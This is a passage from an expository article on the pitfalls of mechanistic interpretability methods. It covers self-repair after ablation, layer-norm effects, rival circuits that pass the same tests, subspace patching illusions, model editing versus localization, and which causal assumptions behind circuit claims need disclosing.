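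This model compensates even though it was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general cause of compensation. Wang and colleagues had suspected dropout, and it may still contribute in GPT-2.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text. They define *self-repair* as the resulting change in the right answer's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed some self-repair on the 2% of tokens where they had the largest direct effects. The repair was partial on average and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the original effect, so removing the head raised the right answer's logit. For a few heads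 with large direct effects, the size of the direct effect hardly predicted how much ablation would change the logit.

Part of this self-repair comes from layer normalization and not from any head or MLP. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so the final division scales up what is left, as it did in Drori's pruned models. If $S$ is the divisor before the ablation and $S'$ the divisor after it, then for a head that affects nothing else,

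$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} \;+\; \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE ,$$

where $\Delta DE$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the right answer's logit is 15, the head adds 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The change is $0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.21$. More than half of the loss has disappeared because the division scaled up everything else by 2%.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that the shrinking divisor offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they advise reading the figure only as a sign that the process matters. Elsewhere they give 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. Zero ablation makes the problem worse. For one head in Pythia-160M, the divisor shrank on 91% of tokens under resample ablation and on every token under zero ablation.

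Self-repair matters less if the aim is only to decide which components belong in a circuit. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so an important head still stands out when its measured effect shrinks by half. This argument works for partial repair on general text. It doesn't help with the name movers, where the repair was nearly complete, or with components near the cut-off, since some heads get more repair than others.

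The safest course is to measure direct effects in the intact model, then hold later components and the normalization divisor at their original values during the ablation. This works for heads that write the answer, but S-inhibition heads act through other heads, so one has to measure their effect along a particular path instead.

### Two circuits for one network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain activity that seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. They had not corrected for the number of places they tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability methods produce similar false findings, including plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

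One remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on random networks. If none of 20 such networks scores as high as the real one, the p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05. Like the control with a nonsense task, this can show that a circuit is more than a product of the search, but not that it is the only circuit that would pass. The paper gives a tiny network in which two circuits pass.

Suppose a network's input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two components, $A$ and $B$, each copy $X$, and the output $Y$ is 1 if either component is 1, so the network always outputs $X$. To test a circuit, we set every component outside it to zero. The circuit {A} still outputs $X$, because $A$ copies the input and $B$ is 0. The circuits {B} and {A, B} also output $X$, so all three are perfectly faithful. The empty circuit always outputs 0, which is wrong whenever $X$ is 1.

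Requiring the smallest faithful circuit makes the problem worse. It keeps {A} and {B} as separate candidates but excludes {A, B}, the only circuit that matches the network. There is also no neutral way to choose between {A} and {B}, because swapping the two components leaves the network unchanged.

More interventions can separate the candidate circuits. The table shows the output after setting one component to a fixed value, both in the network and in each circuit. Setting a component outside a circuit does not change that circuit's output, because the test already holds the component at zero.

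| Intervention | Network | Circuit {A} | Circuit {B} | Circuit {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $X$ | $X$ | $X$ | $X$ |
| Set $A$ to 1 | 1 | 1 | $X$ | 1 |
| Set $B$ to 1 | 1 | $X$ | 1 | 1 |
| Set $A$ to 0 | $X$ | 0 | $X$ | $X$ |
| Set $B$ to 0 | $X$ | $X$ | 0 | $X$ |

When $X$ is 0, setting $A$ to 1 makes the network output 1, while the circuit {B} still outputs 0. Setting $B$ to 1 produces the same mismatch for {A}. These are interchange interventions, because 1 is the value that each component takes on the other input. The last two rows also show a mismatch for both circuits. They amount to Wang and colleagues' completeness test, which removes the same component from the circuit and from the model. The example is therefore a case against relying on faithfulness and small size, but not against every test in use.

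In statistics, a question is *identifiable* if the available evidence fits only one answer. Faithfulness alone doesn't make the network's circuit identifiable, but adding the right interventions does. Adding interventions can only shrink the set of circuits that match the network perfectly. In a language model, however, nobody knows beforehand which interventions would separate the candidate circuits, and there are too many combinations to try them all.

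The size of a component's effect doesn't have this problem. Ablating $A$ changes the output by exactly zero, and a better method would give the same number. The mistake is to conclude from this that the network doesn't use $A$.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Maniu and colleagues looked for this ambiguity in toy networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. Several structurally different circuits met the usual criteria, and many remained even when circuits had to be both faithful and minimal. Several alignments with a high-level algorithm also passed, so a good interchange intervention score for one explanation doesn't rule out an equally good score for another that contradicts it. It is unknown how many rival explanations a full language model would allow.

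### When different circuits do the same thing

Having several circuits is less of a problem if they all carry out the same computation, and Bayat Makou and colleagues found that they did. For their copying task, they sorted the vocabulary into four bands by token frequency in the training data and ran ACDC on each band and on a control set drawn from all four.

The resulting 75 circuits seemed specialised, because circuits for rare tokens were larger and each band had some edges that the others lacked. But the edges found for one band also helped on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The computation also still worked after swapping internal activations between bands. Bayat Makou and colleagues call the apparent differences "phantom specialization".

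A test that finds no difference may be too weak to find one, so the comparison procedure was also tried on a case with a real difference. Small transformers were trained to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue in the prompt. They had to either copy a token from earlier in the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. In six models, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the comparison procedure found that the circuits differed in both structure and function.

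A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave the same result as the copying task. The comparison had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, so it could have missed smaller ones. It covered only edges between whole components, not token positions or features inside the components.

This reply is strong for claims about *what* a model computes. In the two-component network, "it copies its input" is true whichever circuit one finds. The reply doesn't work for claims about *where* the computation happens, because "the network relies on A and not on B" is still false. Rival circuits may also disagree. Drori's circuits for predicting pronouns reached the same target loss, but many of them failed when both names had the same gender. Before treating two circuits as equivalent, one has to run each on the other's prompts and on new prompts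 where their outputs might differ.

### Patches that work through an unused pathway

A head's activation usually carries several pieces of information at once. To isolate one of them, researchers patch a *subspace* by choosing one or more directions in the activation and copying over only the part that lies along them. They often train these directions to make the patch as effective as possible. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed that such a patch can have exactly the predicted effect through a different mechanism from the one proposed.

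For example, a model could have three neurons with values $(x, 0, x)$ on input $x$, and an output equal to twice the second neuron plus the third. The output is therefore $x$, and it comes entirely from the third neuron. The first neuron varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, while the second would affect the output if it weren't always 0.

Now take a run on $x = 1$ and patch in the value from $x = 3$, along the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which weights the first two neurons equally:

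$$h = (1,0,1), \qquad h' = (3,0,3), \qquad h + \big(v^\top (h'-h)\big)\,v = (2,1,1).$$

The output is now $2 \times 1 + 1 = 3$, as if the input had been 3. The patch took the difference between the two inputs from a neuron that can't influence the output and used it to activate a neuron that is normally inactive. It didn't change the third neuron, which alone determines the output in the intact network. Someone who saw only the patched output would wrongly conclude that the network stores its input along $v$.

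Patching each neuron separately shows the problem. Patching only the first or only the second does nothing, whereas patching the third gives 3. The patched run is also suspicious because the second neuron has a value of 1, which it never takes on a real input.

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and report examples from the indirect object task and from factual recall. They don't reject subspace patching altogether, and they describe a case on the indirect object task where it worked as intended, in a part of the model that earlier circuit analysis had already suggested held the information.

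In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues argue that Makelov and colleagues define an illusion too broadly, because intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions. They also attribute the examples from real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

The objection to the definition has some merit. When a model spreads information over many neurons, a direction that captures it will often include neurons that don't affect the output, and that alone shouldn't discredit the direction. But the three-neuron example doesn't depend on the definition. It shows that the right output can come from a pathway the network doesn't use, so a successful subspace patch needs further evidence. One can patch the parts of the direction separately, check that the patched activations stay within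 their normal range, and test on prompts not used to train the direction. Researchers still disagree about how often trained directions mislead in practice.

### Where to patch and where to edit

If patching shows where a model stores a fact, that should be the best place to change it. Meng and colleagues relied on this idea when they edited a middle-layer MLP to support their account of factual recall. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested it in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) by comparing causal tracing results with the success of edits at different layers.

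Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing gave no useful guidance about which MLP layer to edit to replace one fact with another. Edits could succeed in layers where tracing did not locate the fact. They also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. For one of these, the tracing results were related to success, but the choice of layer still predicted it far better.

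The usual reply is that explaining a model and editing it are different goals. An edited MLP can add a new answer to the residual stream no matter where the model normally retrieves the old one. Makelov and colleagues connect this to their illusion by showing that the kind of edit Meng and colleagues used is closely related to patching a single direction. Such an edit could therefore also work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

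The reply is right that Hase and colleagues' result doesn't refute the claim that information about a fact passes through the middle layers of the intact model. But the result does make a successful edit there poor evidence that the model stored the fact in those layers, since edits elsewhere can succeed too. Anyone who wants to change a model should test the edit at several layers, whatever the patching results suggest.

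### What a causal claim assumes

Each of these mistakes involves an unstated assumption. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists three assumptions that researchers make when they use patching to argue that a circuit causes a behaviour.

- **Circuit completeness.** The chosen components account for every causal pathway. Backups and parallel pathways violate this.
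- **Pathway exclusivity.** The patch doesn't activate a pathway that is normally dormant, as it did in the example with three neurons.
- **Metric sufficiency.** The output measure captures the behaviour in question. The logit difference between "Mary" and "John", for instance, can't show why the model outputs a name at all.

Lin and Liu argue that good scores on tests such as faithfulness can't replace these assumptions. They ask authors to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. They borrow this practice from economists, who routinely defend the assumptions behind their causal estimates.

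Lin and Liu's evidence that the field needs such a rule is weaker than their argument for it. In ten papers that they selected, they found no section devoted to these assumptions, though six papers discussed them in part. They extended the audit to 30 papers, but the two coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't check the body of each paper. The coders also agreed poorly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (a kappa of 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Lin and Liu also describe the indirect object study as patching 10 heads, although its circuit has 26. That study tested completeness and reported large failures, so the researchers did not simply take completeness for granted.

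*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) focuses on matching each claim to the right kind of evidence. It uses computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of three kinds of causal question and illustrates it with a model that refuses harmful requests.

| Question | What a positive result supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
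| Association: do some activations predict refusal? | One can read refusal off this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention: does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing them affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold on new kinds of prompt |
| Counterfactual: on one prompt where the model complied, would a given change have made it refuse? | The change would have caused refusal in that run | The same change would work on other prompts |

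Most circuit studies provide evidence of the second kind. Joshi and colleagues say that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too strong for claims about a particular component, because one can rerun the same prompt with a different activation and read the answer directly. McGrath and colleagues point out that researchers know a network's causal structure down to its individual parameters. Joshi and colleagues' warning applies better to claims about concepts, such as how the model would have answered if it had represented a request as harmless, because nobody knows exactly which activations to change.

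Joshi and colleagues also stress that what one can learn depends on the interventions available. Two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, look and weigh the same until someone brings a magnet near them. Similarly, in the two-component network, setting one component to 1 reveals a difference that ablating everything outside the circuit does not.

### From "changes the output" to "is the mechanism"

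The table lists claims about a component or circuit, roughly from weakest to strongest, with the evidence that each one needs.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Changing this component changes the output | A patch or ablation, reported with its prompts, replacement values and output measure |
| The component carries information that matters for the task | Patches between matched prompts, and control prompts on which the same patch should do little |
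| The intact model uses the component for the task | Its direct effect, or its effect along a specific path, with later components held at their clean values and the patched activation within its normal range |
| The circuit is enough to produce the behaviour | Faithfulness on new prompts under several kinds of ablation, compared with random circuits |
| The circuit contains everything the model uses | Agreement between circuit and model after the same changes to single components and to groups, including changes chosen to make them disagree |
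| The circuit computes the answer in the way described | Interchange interventions for which the description and its rivals predict different outputs |
| The circuit is the mechanism | All of the above, and no known rival that passes the same tests |

A circuit can meet a later standard without meeting an earlier one. Drori's circuit for a nonsense task was enough to produce the required words, but there is no reason to think the intact model uses it. The last claim is always provisional, because someone may think of a new rival or a better intervention. If several circuits pass every test, it is accurate to report all of them. For the two-component network, someone who had tested only faithfulness should report that either component is enough, not that the network uses A.

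The indirect object circuit meets some of these standards and fails others. Wang and colleagues have good evidence for one part of their description, that the duplicate token and induction heads mainly pass on the position of the repeated name rather than the name itself. When they replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences that changed the position signal, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. With outputs from sentences that had a different name in the same position, it fell by less than 8% as much. If the heads mainly passed on the name, the second replacement should have had the larger effect.

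The greedy search for incompleteness showed that the circuit fails the standard of containing everything the model uses. The evidence supports the claims that GPT-2 small uses this route and that some of its heads carry the information described, but it does not show that the circuit is the whole mechanism.
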